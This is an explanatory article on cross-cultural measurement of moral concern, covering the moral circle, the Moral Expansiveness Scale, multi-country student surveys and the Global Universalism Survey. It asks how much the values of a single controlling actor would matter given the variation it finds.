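# How widely people extend moral concern across cultures, and what it would mean if one actor controlled the future

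## Moral standing, the moral circle and the idea of a single controller

Moral concern means caring about others' welfare for their own sake. Nearly everyone has it for family and friends. Beyond that, people differ over how much they owe to foreigners, whether a chicken's pain matters, whether people who will live centuries from now have any claim on people alive today, and what to think about machines that might have feelings. Psychologists and survey researchers have tried to measure these differences in many countries. The differences would become more important if one person, group or state came to control most of the world's resources, because that actor's view of who matters might then shape the lives of nearly everyone else.

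Philosophers say a being has moral standing, or moral status, if its interests count morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal, which has moral standing if there is at least some reason to spare it suffering for its own sake, whatever the effect on anyone else. Kant, by contrast, thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might harden them towards other people. Someone who follows that advice treats animals well but grants them no standing. *Moral Status*, a philosophical account that bases standing on interests, explains that a painting or a car has none because nothing can go well or badly for it.

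Standing is also separate from special ties. A child's standing gives everyone the same reason not to kill the child, and parenthood gives a parent a further reason. So a mother who would save her own child before a stranger's has not ranked the two children's standing. Someone who saves a person before a rabbit need not have ranked their standing either, since she may think the rabbit loses less by dying. Survey answers to "Whom would you help first?" are therefore hard to interpret, because they may reflect special ties or beliefs about how much each would lose, rather than standing.

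### The moral circle in Lecky and Singer

The moral circle is the set of beings to which a person grants moral standing. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, find an early version of the image in Hierocles, a second-century Stoic who described a person's duties as strongest towards those closest to him. They credit the idea that the circle grows to the historian William Edward Hartpole Lecky, writing in 1869. Lecky asked why people in different eras judged the same act so differently, such as gladiators killing each other for sport. He answered that moral standards change but always in the same direction, with people's kindly feelings extending at first only to the family, then to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all of humanity, and finally animals.

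Singer (1981) used Lecky's passage as the epigraph to *The Expanding Circle* and proposed that reasoning drives the expansion it describes. Suppose a villager has to justify her conduct to the rest of the village. "It benefits me" will not persuade them, since each of them could say the same, so she has to treat her own interests as one set among many. She then has trouble explaining why her village's interests should outrank the next village's, because she has already given up "it is mine" as a reason. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that people step onto meaning to travel a few metres, only to find it hard to avoid going all the way.

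Singer limits moral concern to sentient beings, those that can have experiences that feel good or bad. He argues that a tree that feels nothing has no interests, so including it would make no difference. Among sentient beings, he asks for equal consideration of similar interests, which demands less than equal treatment. A mouse's pain counts as much as a similar pain in a human, but the mouse has no interest in an education.

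One of Singer's own examples, the law of inheritance, shows the moral circle widening, narrowing and widening again. In many parts of Europe, the authorities once confiscated the property of foreigners who died there. The French National Assembly abolished the practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. Within a few years, the Code Napoléon limited the reform to foreigners whose own countries gave French citizens the same right, a restriction France dropped in 1819. England did not give foreigners equal rights to inherit until 1870. Singer also accepts that reasoning was not the only cause of the widening. The sociologist Edward Westermarck had attributed it to growing communities, which extended people's sympathies, and Singer thinks both explanations can be true.

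Singer's evidence that the tendency reaches beyond Europe is that some version of the golden rule appears in Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Indian and Stoic teaching. This shows what moral teachers taught, but it is rather weak evidence about everyone else. Singer observes that virtually no one gives strangers' interests as much consideration as their own family's. Learning what ordinary people in different cultures think requires asking them or watching what they do.

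### Breadth, weight and generosity

Most people's moral concern comes in degrees rather than dividing beings into those inside a circle and those outside it. Anthis and Paez describe it as a gradient that falls off with physical distance, social distance and unlikeness to oneself. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, likewise object to early psychological studies that sorted beings into "in" or "out". "A wide circle" could therefore refer to breadth (how many kinds of beings the circle includes), weight (how much an included being's interests count against those of others) or generosity (how much a person gives up for others in total, however she divides it).

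Universalism means giving a stranger the same weight as a member of one's own group, however generous one is overall. Suppose two people have the same income. One gives away £40 a year, split equally among a cousin, a neighbour, a stranger in town and a stranger on another continent. The other gives £4,000 a year, all of it to relatives. The first person is far more universalist, although the second gives a hundred times as much. Their gifts reveal little about the breadth of their moral concern, because neither gave anything to animals and either might still think animals matter.

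If the second person sends 5 per cent of her £4,000 abroad, the stranger there receives £200 from her and £10 from the even-handed giver, even though she remains heavily partial to her family. The amount a being receives depends on the total as well as on the share.

*Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) reports a case where the distinction matters. One of its studies measured both the total moral concern that participants allocated and the proportion that went to humans. More conservative participants gave humans a larger proportion, though the link was weak (a standardised coefficient of 0.13, after allowing for age, gender and education). Politics did not reliably predict the total, so measuring only the total would have missed this link.

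The Moral Expansiveness Scale, the questionnaire that Crimston and colleagues shortened, combines the breadth and weight of concern in a single score, so moderate concern for all thirty beings listed scores the same as the highest concern for twenty and none for the other ten. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* treats moral expansiveness and impartial beneficence (a willingness to help people regardless of who they are) as two orientations, and reports that both were higher in two groups of unusual altruists than in a comparison group. They may therefore be separate traits that often occur together.

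What people say also differs from what they do. Anthis and Paez cite a survey in which about 87 per cent of US adults agreed that farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do, yet only 5 to 6 per cent of Americans call themselves vegetarian. The comparison is slightly unfair, because someone can believe that a cow feels pain without believing that its pain matters much.

### Four hard cases

Strangers, animals, future people and machines are all hard cases for the moral circle. Few people now openly deny that strangers have moral standing, but most give them little weight in practice. People disagree about whether animals should be subject to speciesism, which means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* recounts that Singer compared speciesism to racism. Many people find the comparison absurd.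 Future people, who may or will exist but do not yet, cannot complain or return a favour, and present choices affect which of them will ever live. There is no agreed test for sentient AI, an artificial system that has, or is assumed to have, sentience, so people must decide whether a machine is sentient and how much moral weight to give it at the same time.

Researchers have extensive evidence on moral concern for strangers, a fair amount on concern for animals, much less on concern for future people, and the least on concern for machines.

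### What it takes to compare countries

Suppose researchers ask people in forty countries how much a stranger's interests count. The answers will vary, partly because national averages differ and partly because compatriots disagree. The between-country share is the part of all differences between respondents that is down to which country they come from. In terms of variance, the usual statistical measure of spread:

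between-country share = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

The share of variance that lies between countries can range from zero, where every country has the same average, to 100 per cent, where people within each country agree completely. With a share of 10 per cent, two people from different countries typically differ only about 5 per cent more than two people from the same one. Even then, among forty countries, the highest and lowest averages could easily lie more than one standard deviation apart (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of an individual from the overall average). Careless answers lower the share by adding noise within each country.

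Bad translation can make countries look more different than they are by shifting a whole country's answers at once. A question has measurement invariance if people with the same attitude would give the same answer wherever they live. This can easily fail, because the word for "concern" may suggest duty in one language and affection in another, "stranger" may bring to mind a foreigner or someone from the next street, and people in some places avoid the ends of a rating scale. Researchers therefore check whether the questions group together in the same way in each country, whether each one tracks the underlying attitude equally closely, and whether equal attitudes produce equal answers. They can compare national averages only if the last condition holds, and it is the hardest to establish.

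Even within one country, the order in which people rank others for moral concern seems more consistent than the way those others group together. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* reports four studies with Chinese participants. Average concern fell in the same order in all four, from family and close friends down to murderers. But the grouping of beings found in the first study fitted the data acceptably in the second and fourth, and less well in the third. Wording raises a related worry, since a child can care a great deal about a toy without giving it moral consideration. *The developmental origins of moral concern*, a study of children, used "care" as a stand-in for moral consideration and acknowledges that this may be a limitation.

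Who answers the survey also affects the results. Crimston and colleagues built and tested their short scale on American volunteers. The first sample was 145 people who had been reading a popular science article, and the next two were 549 and 609 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Such samples are reasonable for refining a questionnaire but are a poor basis for conclusions about people worldwide. Waytz and colleagues quote the political scientist Christian Welzel's view that safety and wealth free people to feel solidarity beyond their own group. If he is right, samples from rich countries will tend to overstate how wide the typical moral circle is. Student samples also hide much of the disagreement within a country, because students are similar in age and schooling. This can distort both the average and the share of variation attributed to differences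 between countries.

Findings from narrow samples can still hold elsewhere, though. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* examined whether people judge a wrong less severely when it happens far away or long ago, or when an authority approves of it. Earlier studies had covered Western and small-scale societies but no large East Asian one. Participants in Seoul and Los Angeles showed this tendency to a roughly similar degree, even though they explained wrongdoing differently. Both cities are big and rich, so the result tells us more about the effect of culture than of poverty.

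### A single controller

A controller is a person, small group or state whose values determine how most resources are used for a long time. No such actor exists today. Rival states, markets, laws and public opinion limit how far any one person's moral circle can affect the world, and people with an unusually narrow circle in one place may meet resistance from people with a wider one elsewhere. A controller would be much less limited by these constraints.

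The stakes depend heavily on which beings matter morally. Anthis and Paez estimate that there are around 8 billion humans, over 100 billion domestic animals, perhaps trillions of wild birds and mammals, and over a quintillion (a billion billion) insects and other tiny animals. They add that in the distant future the same resources might support many more simple minds than human ones. If even a small fraction of the animals alive today are sentient, most sentient beings are not human, and a controller who cared equally about every living person could still disregard most of them.

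*Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* distinguishes risks to the number of future beings from risks to the quality of their lives, and argues for working on the second by widening the moral circle. This assumes that moral concern strongly affects how beings are treated, which may not be true. A controller might protect animals only because, as Kant argued, cruelty to animals makes people crueler to each other, or might neglect people whose moral standing it fully accepts. It is therefore unclear how far a single controller's moral circle would determine how most beings fare.

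## How the breadth of moral concern is measured, and what 36 countries show

How much a controller's moral circle would matter depends partly on how much moral circles vary between people and between countries. Much of the cross-country evidence comes from the Moral Expansiveness Scale, a questionnaire that psychologists in Australia published in 2016. In 2018, researchers began giving it to students in 36 countries.

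### Thirty beings and four circles

Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues designed the measure in *Moral Expansiveness* to capture both the breadth and the weight of moral concern. Respondents place thirty entities, including a coral reef and a rose bush, on a diagram of concentric circles. The inner circle is for those that deserve the "highest level of moral concern and standing" and whose welfare the respondent feels a personal duty to protect. The outer circle means moderate concern and a much weaker sense of duty, and the fringes mean minimal concern and no duty. Things outside the boundary are those whose treatment it would be "extreme or nonsensical" to worry about.

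Each being scores 3 in the inner circle, 2 in the outer circle, 1 on the fringes and 0 outside. The thirty beings fall into ten categories of three, so each category can contribute up to 9 points to a total between 0 and 90. The table gives the average for each category among the 117 Americans in the scale's first study, followed by the answers of two invented respondents, Marta and Joseph.

| Category | Beings | US average (0–9) | Marta | Joseph |
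|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member, close friend, partner | 8.90 | 9 | 9 |
| In-group | fellow citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 6.40 | 9 | 3 |
| Revered people | charity worker, national leader, soldier | 5.39 | 9 | 3 |
| Stigmatised people | person with an intellectual disability, LGBT+ person, refugee | 5.35 | 9 | 3 |
| Out-group | person of another religion, supporter of an opposing party, foreigner | 4.52 | 9 | 3 |
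| Animals thought more sentient | dolphin, chimpanzee, cow | 3.85 | 0 | 6 |
| Environment | old-growth forest, coral reef, national park | 3.53 | 0 | 6 |
| Animals thought less sentient | fish, chicken, bee | 2.64 | 0 | 6 |
| Plants | apple tree, rose bush, redwood | 2.52 | 0 | 6 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total (0–90)** | | **44.2** | **45** | **45** |

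Marta and Joseph have the same moral expansiveness but very different moral circles. Marta gives every person except the villains her highest concern and gives animals none. Joseph cares most about his family and friends, places everyone else except the villains on the fringes of his concern, and ranks a chicken above a refugee. A refugee would fare better under Marta's priorities, but a cow would fare better under Joseph's. Since their totals are equal, a country of Martas would have the same average as a country of Josephs.

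Real respondents can also reach similar average scores in different ways. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, 151 children aged four to ten placed pictures of people, animals and objects on a three-ring mat. Average concern did not change with age, even though younger children tended to care a lot or not at all and older ones put more beings in between.

The meaning of a high score also depends on what the scale includes. Six of the thirty entries are plants or landscapes, so someone who agrees with Singer that only sentient beings have moral standing can score at most 72. The list contains no future people or machines, so a high score doesn't show whether someone's moral concern extends to them. Crimston and colleagues tried including objects, such as rocks, but dropped the category because most participants struggled to think about an object's moral standing.

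Another difficulty is that the definitions of the circles combine moral standing with personal responsibility. Someone may grant strangers equal standing but feel less responsible for them, like the mother who would save her own child first. Putting strangers in the outer circle for that reason would lower their score. Crimston and colleagues tested whether scores simply reflected a general sense of personal responsibility and concluded that they did not. This addresses the worry about people who feel responsible for everything, but a lower score could still reflect special ties rather than a narrower circle.

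### Do the scores predict anything?

Scores correlate modestly with willingness to make sacrifices. In a study of 119 Americans, people with higher totals were more likely to put humanitarian causes abroad ahead of national interests (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also said they were more willing to give a kidney to people such as a refugee or a convicted murderer (0.25). These choices were hypothetical and required no actual sacrifice.

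A later study in the same paper gave participants a chance to join a letter-writing campaign for the Non-human Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals. Each extra point on the scale raised the odds of joining by about 6 per cent, after allowing for empathy, religiosity and several other traits. At that rate, a 13-point difference, about one standard deviation, would roughly double the odds. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 11 per cent per point.

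Placing thirty beings takes time, so Crimston and colleagues later built the short form, which keeps one being from each category. For example, a dolphin represents the more sentient animals, and a murderer represents the villains. The researchers randomly assigned American volunteers to one version or the other. The short form's correlations with three measures of altruism ranged from 0.19 to 0.30, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for the full scale, and none of the differences was statistically significant. When people took the short form again five weeks later, their scores were moderately stable.

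On the full scale, economic conservatives had somewhat narrower moral circles (a correlation of −0.25), but on the short form the link almost disappeared (−0.08). Crimston and colleagues say this is because the short form leaves out politically divisive beings such as refugees and national leaders. If they are right, whether conservatives appear to have narrower circles depends a good deal on which beings the researchers list.

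### Four per cent

*Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2022) used the full scale with 6,665 participants from 41 universities in 36 countries, including Uganda, Peru, Japan and Estonia. Their average age was 21.6, and about 63 per cent were women. The average total was 45.93, with a standard deviation of 13.20. That is about 1.5 per being, halfway between the fringes and the outer circle.

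The between-country share was about 4.0 per cent. Chance would almost never produce country differences this large in samples of this size, so the differences are real, but they are small. The share is easier to picture in points on the scale:

total variance = 13.20² ≈ 174.2

standard deviation between countries = √(0.04 × 174.2) ≈ 2.6 points

standard deviation within countries = √(0.96 × 174.2) ≈ 12.9 points

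A gap of 2.6 points is equivalent to moving two or three of the thirty beings by one circle. Students typically differ from their own country's average by five times as much.

A country one standard deviation above the overall average would have an average score of about 48.6, and a country one standard deviation below it would have an average of about 43.3. If scores follow a bell curve and one student is picked at random from each country, the student from the lower-scoring country will have the higher score about 39 per cent of the time. Nationality is therefore a weak predictor of a person's total score, and this would apply to a controller too. Even the highest and lowest of 41 such averages would probably be only about 11 points apart, which is less than one standard deviation within a country.

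Samples from a single country can differ by almost as much. Crimston and colleagues' first two American samples both came from Mechanical Turk and followed the same instructions, yet one averaged 44.2 and the other 54.1. Each sample had more than a hundred people, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The Americans who took the full scale in the short-form study averaged about 46.6.

Kirkland and colleagues' study used only one university in most countries. Anything unusual about that university, or about how its researchers recruited participants, therefore counts as a difference between countries, which may make the estimate that 4 per cent of the variance lies between countries too high. Careless or changeable answers make the estimate too low because they add to the variance within countries. If a quarter of that variance were noise, the true share between countries would be about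 5 per cent. Country would be the main source of difference only if there were far more noise than that.

### Trust, inequality and national wealth

Kirkland and colleagues expected people to have narrower moral circles where social ties were weak. They measured trust by how strongly participants agreed with the statement "I completely trust most other people". They also asked participants how large the gap was between their country's richest and poorest people, and whether people there still shared moral standards and trusted one another (the "social fabric").

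The analysis made two separate comparisons for each of these attitudes. The within-country comparison shows whether students who trust more than their compatriots have wider circles. The between-country comparison shows whether countries with higher average trust have higher average scores. The two can easily give different results. The table gives the estimated change in the total score, with the 95 per cent confidence interval in brackets.

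| Predictor | Within countries | Between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in most people | +0.88 (0.56 to 1.21) | +0.25 (−0.70 to 1.20) |
| Perceived wealth gap | −0.53 (−0.86 to −0.20) | +0.78 (−0.09 to 1.64) |
| Perceived breakdown of the social fabric | −0.36 (−0.68 to −0.03) | +0.10 (−1.00 to 1.20) |
| Actual inequality (Gini coefficient) | – | +1.08 (−0.70 to 2.86) |
| GDP per person | – | −0.56 (−2.26 to 1.14) |
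| Prosperity index | – | −0.32 (−2.90 to 2.25) |
| Democracy index | – | +0.22 (−1.38 to 1.82) |
| Homicide rate | – | +0.37 (−0.86 to 1.60) |

Within countries, students who trusted others had wider moral circles, and those who saw a large wealth gap had narrower ones. Both links are weak. Each estimate is probably for a change of about one standard deviation in the predictor, because the GDP estimate is half a point and an extra dollar of income could hardly move a country's average that much. Even if the trust estimate were for a single step on the seven-point answer scale, the most trusting students would score only about 5 points out of 90 higher than the least trusting.

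Women scored slightly higher than men, older students slightly higher than younger ones, and economic conservatives slightly lower than others. Personal characteristics like these and the four national indicators at the bottom of the table together explained only 1.8 per cent of the variance in scores.

None of the between-country estimates is clearly different from zero. The original scale's developers had suggested that moral expansiveness might rise with GDP, because people whose own needs are met can turn their attention to others. Kirkland and colleagues found no sign of this, but their study could have missed a fairly large effect. The interval for GDP stretches to −2.26, which is most of the typical difference between countries. The study had only 41 samples, and richer countries also tend to be more prosperous and democratic, so it is hard to isolate any one of these factors. Kirkland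 and colleagues mention in a footnote that other national characteristics did predict scores in a separate analysis.

The published article states that direct links with moral expansiveness appeared only within countries. The earlier accepted manuscript by Kirkland and colleagues, held in a Lisbon university's repository, claims that trust is also associated with wider moral circles between countries. Its table gives the same estimate of 0.25 (p = 0.61), so the data did not support the claim.

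In their published paper, Kirkland and colleagues do report a related claim, that low trust helps explain the link between a large perceived wealth gap and narrower moral circles, both within and between countries. For this explanation to work, a larger perceived gap has to go with lower trust, and lower trust has to go with narrower circles. Between countries, only the first is true. Countries whose students saw a larger gap had slightly wider circles, though this could be chance.

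The figures for the social fabric suggest how the analysis reached its result. Multiplying the two steps gives the indirect effect of the wealth gap. Kirkland and colleagues report indirect effects through the social fabric of −0.03 within countries and −0.07 between them. The between-country figure would have been slightly positive if the second step had come from comparing countries (0.19 × 0.10 ≈ 0.02), but using the within-country link gives the reported figure (0.19 × −0.36 ≈ −0.07). The model for trust probably worked the same way. If so, the finding means that countries with a larger perceived gap have less trust and that less trusting individuals have narrower circles, but not that people in those countries have narrower circles.

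The within-country version is more secure, but trust accounts for well under a fifth of the link between the perceived gap and the total. Two other measures of inequality, the actual Gini coefficient and one calculated from students' guesses about the distribution of wealth, had no clear link with moral expansiveness. The direction of cause is also unknown. Kirkland and colleagues accept that people with wide moral circles may find it easier to trust others and may notice inequality more.

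### Rankings, translations and students

Kirkland and colleagues acknowledge that the picture of circles may lead people to rank the beings against each other instead of judging each one separately. Someone who spread the thirty beings evenly over the four options would score 45 however much she cared about them, and the average across all the samples was 45.93. If many participants did this, totals would cluster together and the measured differences between countries would be smaller than the real ones. But this can't fully explain the results, because individual scores varied widely, from 17 to 84 in the first American study.

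Some of the beings also don't mean the same thing in every country. "Supporter of an opposing political party" means something different in a one-party state, and a study in China, *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*, replaced it with "member of a different organization". It also dropped the animals and plants, keeping 18 kinds of people, and scored the difference between the inner circle and the fringes instead of the total. This difference correlated strongly with concern for people on the fringes (−0.89) and only weakly with concern for the inner circle (0.19), so it suits questions about universalism.

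Kirkland and colleagues tested for measurement invariance but reported the results only in a supplement, so the article gives little basis for ranking countries by their averages. Scales of this general kind can pass such tests. *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality* examined a questionnaire about how much people value being caring, fair and honest. About 8 per cent of the quantities that should have matched across 67 countries did not, well below the researchers' limit of 25 per cent. Differences in measurement between countries are less of a problem for the link between trust and wider moral circles, because it compares people who live in the same country and mostly answered in the same language.

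The most obvious weakness is the use of student samples. Comparing students with students keeps age and education roughly constant, which helps isolate the effect of culture. But students in different countries may have more in common with each other than their grandparents do. The samples also lean towards richer countries and include nobody from India, Indonesia or any Arab country.

### Newer surveys

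In *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) reanalysed surveys of 7,443 students and added nationally representative data on 640,178 people from the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey. National characteristics explained 5 to 7 per cent of the variance in how much moral worth people gave to nature and to other humans. The student data probably overlap with Kirkland and colleagues', since the two papers share authors and have nearly the same number of samples. The representative surveys are a separate source, but they used different questions, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Country still accounts for a small part of the variation in both.

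The kinds of beings people include in their moral concern may vary with national development even where the total does not. Rottman, Crimston and Syropoulos had already warned in *Tree-Huggers Versus Human-Lovers* that totals can hide whether someone favours nature or human outsiders. Law and colleagues found that people in more developed countries were more likely to put nature first, whereas Kirkland and colleagues found no connection between national prosperity and the total. So although little of the variation in the total is between countries, countries could differ more in their concern for particular kinds of beings.

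*Group Identity, Moral Expansiveness, and Generosity Across 69 Countries*, a preprint covering 51,404 adults, is the largest survey so far to link moral expansiveness with giving. As in the student study, women, older people and those on the left had wider moral circles. So did people who felt they belonged socially. People high in collective narcissism, the belief that one's own group is exceptional and doesn't get the recognition it deserves, had narrower circles. Identifying strongly with one's nation made no difference.

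Participants in that survey also divided a sum of money between themselves, a national charity and an international one. Those with wider circles kept less and gave more to both charities, so their concern for distant people did not replace concern for people nearby. The data seem to come from 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, because *Predicting attitudinal and behavioral responses to COVID-19 pandemic using machine learning* describes a project from that year with the same numbers of people and countries. In that project, 25 of the national samples matched their countries' populations by age and gender, and the other 44 consisted of whoever the researchers could reach.

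## Concern for strangers at home and abroad

In the 69-country survey of moral expansiveness and giving, people could keep some of the money for themselves. Someone who sent little abroad might have favoured her own country or kept nearly everything. The amount sent abroad therefore reflects both generosity and universalism, which means giving strangers the same weight as one's own group.

Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, separated universalism from generosity by asking people to divide money that they could not keep. They added their questions, the Global Universalism Survey, to the 2020 Gallup World Poll and got answers from 63,788 people in 60 countries, which together have about 85 per cent of the world's population. The samples are nationally representative, unlike the student samples behind much of the evidence on moral expansiveness.

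Interviewers asked each person to imagine having earned $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, and having to divide all of it between two people with the same standard of living. The first two questions paired a random stranger from the respondent's own country with a relative, a friend, a neighbour, someone of the same religion, or someone of the same ethnic background. Each respondent got two of these five pairings, chosen at random. The last question paired a random stranger from the respondent's country with one from anywhere in the world.

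The main score, composite universalism, is the average percentage of the money given to the more distant person, with the domestic and foreign questions counting equally. Someone who always splits the money equally scores 50, and someone who always gives everything to the closer person scores 0. Because the recipients are equally well off, the task leaves out the greater poverty of people abroad as a common reason for sending them money.

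### From shares to weights

Cappelen and colleagues use a simple model to turn a split into the weight that a person gives each recipient. Suppose a respondent gives weight G to the in-group member's welfare and weight S to the stranger's. If x is the in-group member's share of the money, the respondent picks the x that maximises:

G × ln(x) + S × ln(1 − x)

The logarithm means that extra money does less good the more a person has, so a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice as much. At the best split, moving a cent either way gains nothing, which requires G/x to equal S/(1 − x). Rearranging gives:

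in-group member's share = G ÷ (G + S)

stranger's relative weight = S ÷ G = stranger's share ÷ in-group member's share

Doubling both weights leaves the split unchanged, so overall generosity drops out.

In China, India and Israel, the more distant person received about 26 per cent on average. This implies that a stranger's interests count 0.26 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 0.35 times as much as an in-group member's. In Ethiopia, the average was 46 per cent, which implies a weight of 0.46 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 0.85.

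These figures describe each country as if it were one person. If half of a country's people split the money equally with strangers and the other half gave them nothing, the average share given would be 25 per cent and the implied weight would be a third, although nobody there would give strangers that weight.

The weights also depend on the assumption that respondents think only about the gift, but they might think about everything the recipients will have afterwards. If each recipient already has $5,000, another $1,000 hardly changes how much either needs the next dollar, so even a slight preference for the in-group member would produce a lopsided split.

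| Stranger's share | Example | Relative weight, gift alone | Relative weight if each already has $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | China, India, Israel | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 37% | average respondent | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 46% | Ethiopia | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 50% | equal split | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The countries rank in the same order under both assumptions, and an equal split always means equal weights. But the size of the gap between China and Ethiopia depends heavily on how people think about the question, which is hard to know.

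Combining the domestic and foreign answers gives a rough weight for foreigners relative to in-group members. In the average country, respondents gave 38.1 per cent to strangers when the alternative was in-group members, and 37.5 per cent to foreigners when the alternative was compatriots. If respondents think only about the gift, a stranger at home counts about 0.62 times as much as an in-group member, and a foreigner about 0.60 times as much as a stranger at home. A foreigner would then count about 0.37 times as much as a relative, friend or other in-group member, although no respondent made that choice directly.

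### Individuals and countries

About 27 per cent of respondents split the money equally, 6 per cent always gave everything to the closer person, and 60 per cent favoured the closer person less strongly. The remaining 7 per cent gave slightly more to the stranger. In 55 of the 60 countries, people favoured family most. They showed less favouritism towards people who only shared their religion or ethnic background. Yet they favoured compatriots over foreigners fairly strongly, and since a random compatriot is also a stranger, personal ties can't fully explain this.

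Country explains 8.4 per cent of the variance in composite universalism, compared with about 4 per cent for moral expansiveness. Because each score rests on two or three answers, some of the variation within countries must be noise. Even if half of it were noise, country would explain only about 15 per cent of the remaining variance.

Country averages still differ a good deal. They are relatively high in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, and lower in East Asia, South Asia and Eastern Europe, but there are many exceptions. Uganda, for example, has the fifth-lowest average of the 60 countries, although the four highest are also in sub-Saharan Africa (Ethiopia, Zambia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe).

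Richer countries are not more universalist. The correlation between national income and composite universalism is −0.24, which could be chance (p = 0.07). This negative correlation comes entirely from the domestic questions, where it is −0.43, compared with −0.01 for choices between compatriots and foreigners. These results are hard to reconcile with Welzel's view that wealth widens solidarity, but they match the lack of any clear link between GDP and moral expansiveness.

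Before seeing the data, Cappelen and colleagues predicted that graduates and city dwellers would be more universalist, as earlier studies in rich Western countries had found. The prediction held in the rich West, but in low- and middle-income countries, graduates and people in big cities were less universalist than their compatriots. In rich countries outside the West, such as Japan and South Korea, graduates did not clearly differ from non-graduates. A researcher with only Western data might have concluded that education widens people's concern for strangers.

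Age and sex were more consistently linked to universalism. Men gave the more distant person about 2 points less than women did, and people above their country's median age gave about 2 points less than younger people. Religious people gave about 1 point less than non-religious people, and this gap was larger in the rich West than elsewhere. These differences are small compared with the variation among people of the same age, sex and religion.

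Universalists were more likely to support reducing inequality, admitting immigrants and helping poor people abroad. These links were about twice as strong in rich Western countries as in rich countries elsewhere, and universalism explained very little of people's political views in poorer countries. In much of the world, therefore, how someone would split $1,000 is a poor predictor of the policies she would choose if she had power.

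Half of the respondents, chosen at random, were asked to do what they thought was morally right. This instruction made almost no difference. The closer person received 63.4 per cent on average without it and 0.6 percentage points less with it. A further instruction to assume that both recipients were equally good people had no clear effect.

In *Moral universalism*, a VoxEU summary for general readers, the three economists infer that variation in universalism mostly reflects disagreement about what is right. On this reading, a man who gives his brother $900 believes he should, and he isn't falling short of an ideal of impartiality. The small difference between the two versions of the question supports this but doesn't prove it, because different people answered each version. Some people may also have treated the ordinary question as a moral one, since their own money was not at stake.

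Even if they are right, a low score may reflect special ties rather than a denial of strangers' moral standing.

### Reversed answers, imaginary money and looking good

In about 11 per cent of decisions, the respondent gave less to the closer person than to the more distant one. Some people may prefer this, but Cappelen and colleagues suspect that respondents or interviewers often mixed up the two recipients. They base this on another poll question, which asked whether the respondent had helped a stranger in the past month. The likelihood of having helped one rose with the share of money given to strangers up to half, then fell as the share increased further.

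The economists therefore reversed the answers of the 6.8 per cent of respondents who never favoured the closer person and favoured the more distant one in at least half of their decisions. The most common pattern in this group was to give the more distant person everything every time. Reversing those answers moves a person's score from 100 to 0, so the recoding may have lowered the world average by as much as 7 points. Cappelen and colleagues report that nearly all their results are very similar without the recoding, and also when they drop these respondents along with an equal number at the other end of the scale.

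People with higher universalism scores are also more likely to say that they recently helped a stranger. Those who score 50 are about 6 percentage points more likely to say so than those who score 0, and the correlation across countries is 0.36. This check is weaker than it looks, because the economists also used the question about helping strangers to justify reversing answers. The World Values Survey provides a better check. In countries with higher universalism, people's trust in strangers, foreigners and followers of other religions is closer to their trust in family, neighbours and acquaintances (universalism's correlation with the gap is −0.41).

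Because the money was imaginary, being fair cost people nothing. Cappelen and colleagues cite American research in which hypothetical splits closely tracked splits of real money. The universalists in that research also donated less to local organisations and more to national and international ones. Nobody has run those checks across the 60 countries.

People may also have answered to look good. An equal split is an easy answer that nobody will criticise, and it accounts for half of all the decisions. If people everywhere felt this pressure equally, it would raise the averages without affecting comparisons between countries, but they may not have. Gallup conducted most interviews by telephone and used face-to-face interviews only in India and Pakistan. If sitting opposite an interviewer makes people want to seem impartial, those two countries should have scored unusually high, yet both are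 among the eight lowest. But some respondents may have wanted to look loyal to their families instead.

### Kinship and democracy as explanations

According to one theory, countries differ partly because of how people once made a living. Where people worked and traded mainly with relatives, they benefited from loyalty to relatives, so families had good reason to teach it. Some researchers add that the medieval Western Church weakened extended families, so Christian societies should now be more universalist. Irrigation may have had a similar effect to kinship, because farmers who shared canals depended on their neighbours more than farmers who relied on rain did.

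Cappelen and colleagues compared these histories with composite universalism across countries. The table also includes democracy.

| Characteristic of the country | Correlation with universalism | After allowing for national income |
|---|---|---|
| Tightness of ancestral kinship | −0.18 | −0.42 |
| Rate of cousin marriage (log) | −0.32 | −0.44 |
| Ancestral reliance on irrigation | −0.33 | −0.38 |
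| Share of Christians | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Democracy score | 0.22 | 0.42 |

All the correlations are in the predicted direction, but ancestral kinship is clearly linked to universalism only after adjusting for income. The raw correlation could easily be chance (p = 0.17). The five rows are also not independent evidence, because neighbouring countries share much of their history and the Church's influence on marriage is part of the argument for both kinship and Christianity. Cappelen and colleagues also ran planned tests of universalism against inequality, education, property rights and foreign aid, and mostly found no significant link.

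For democracy, they could also compare age groups within countries. Elderly Spaniards spent decades under Franco's dictatorship, while young Spaniards have known only democracy. In Venezuela, older people have spent more of their lives under democracy than young people have. If democracy makes people more universalist, the young should be more universalist relative to the old in Spain than in Venezuela. Making this comparison across all the countries controls for anything shared by everyone in a country or by everyone of a given age.

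Each extra point in a person's average lifetime democracy score, which runs from 0 to 10, was associated with 0.38 points more universalism. The difference between a whole life under the most democratic institutions and one under the least democratic would therefore be about 4 points. Among 2,741 migrants, the economists also compared people who now live in the same country but were born in different ones. Each extra point in the birth country's democracy score was associated with 0.2 to 0.3 points more universalism.

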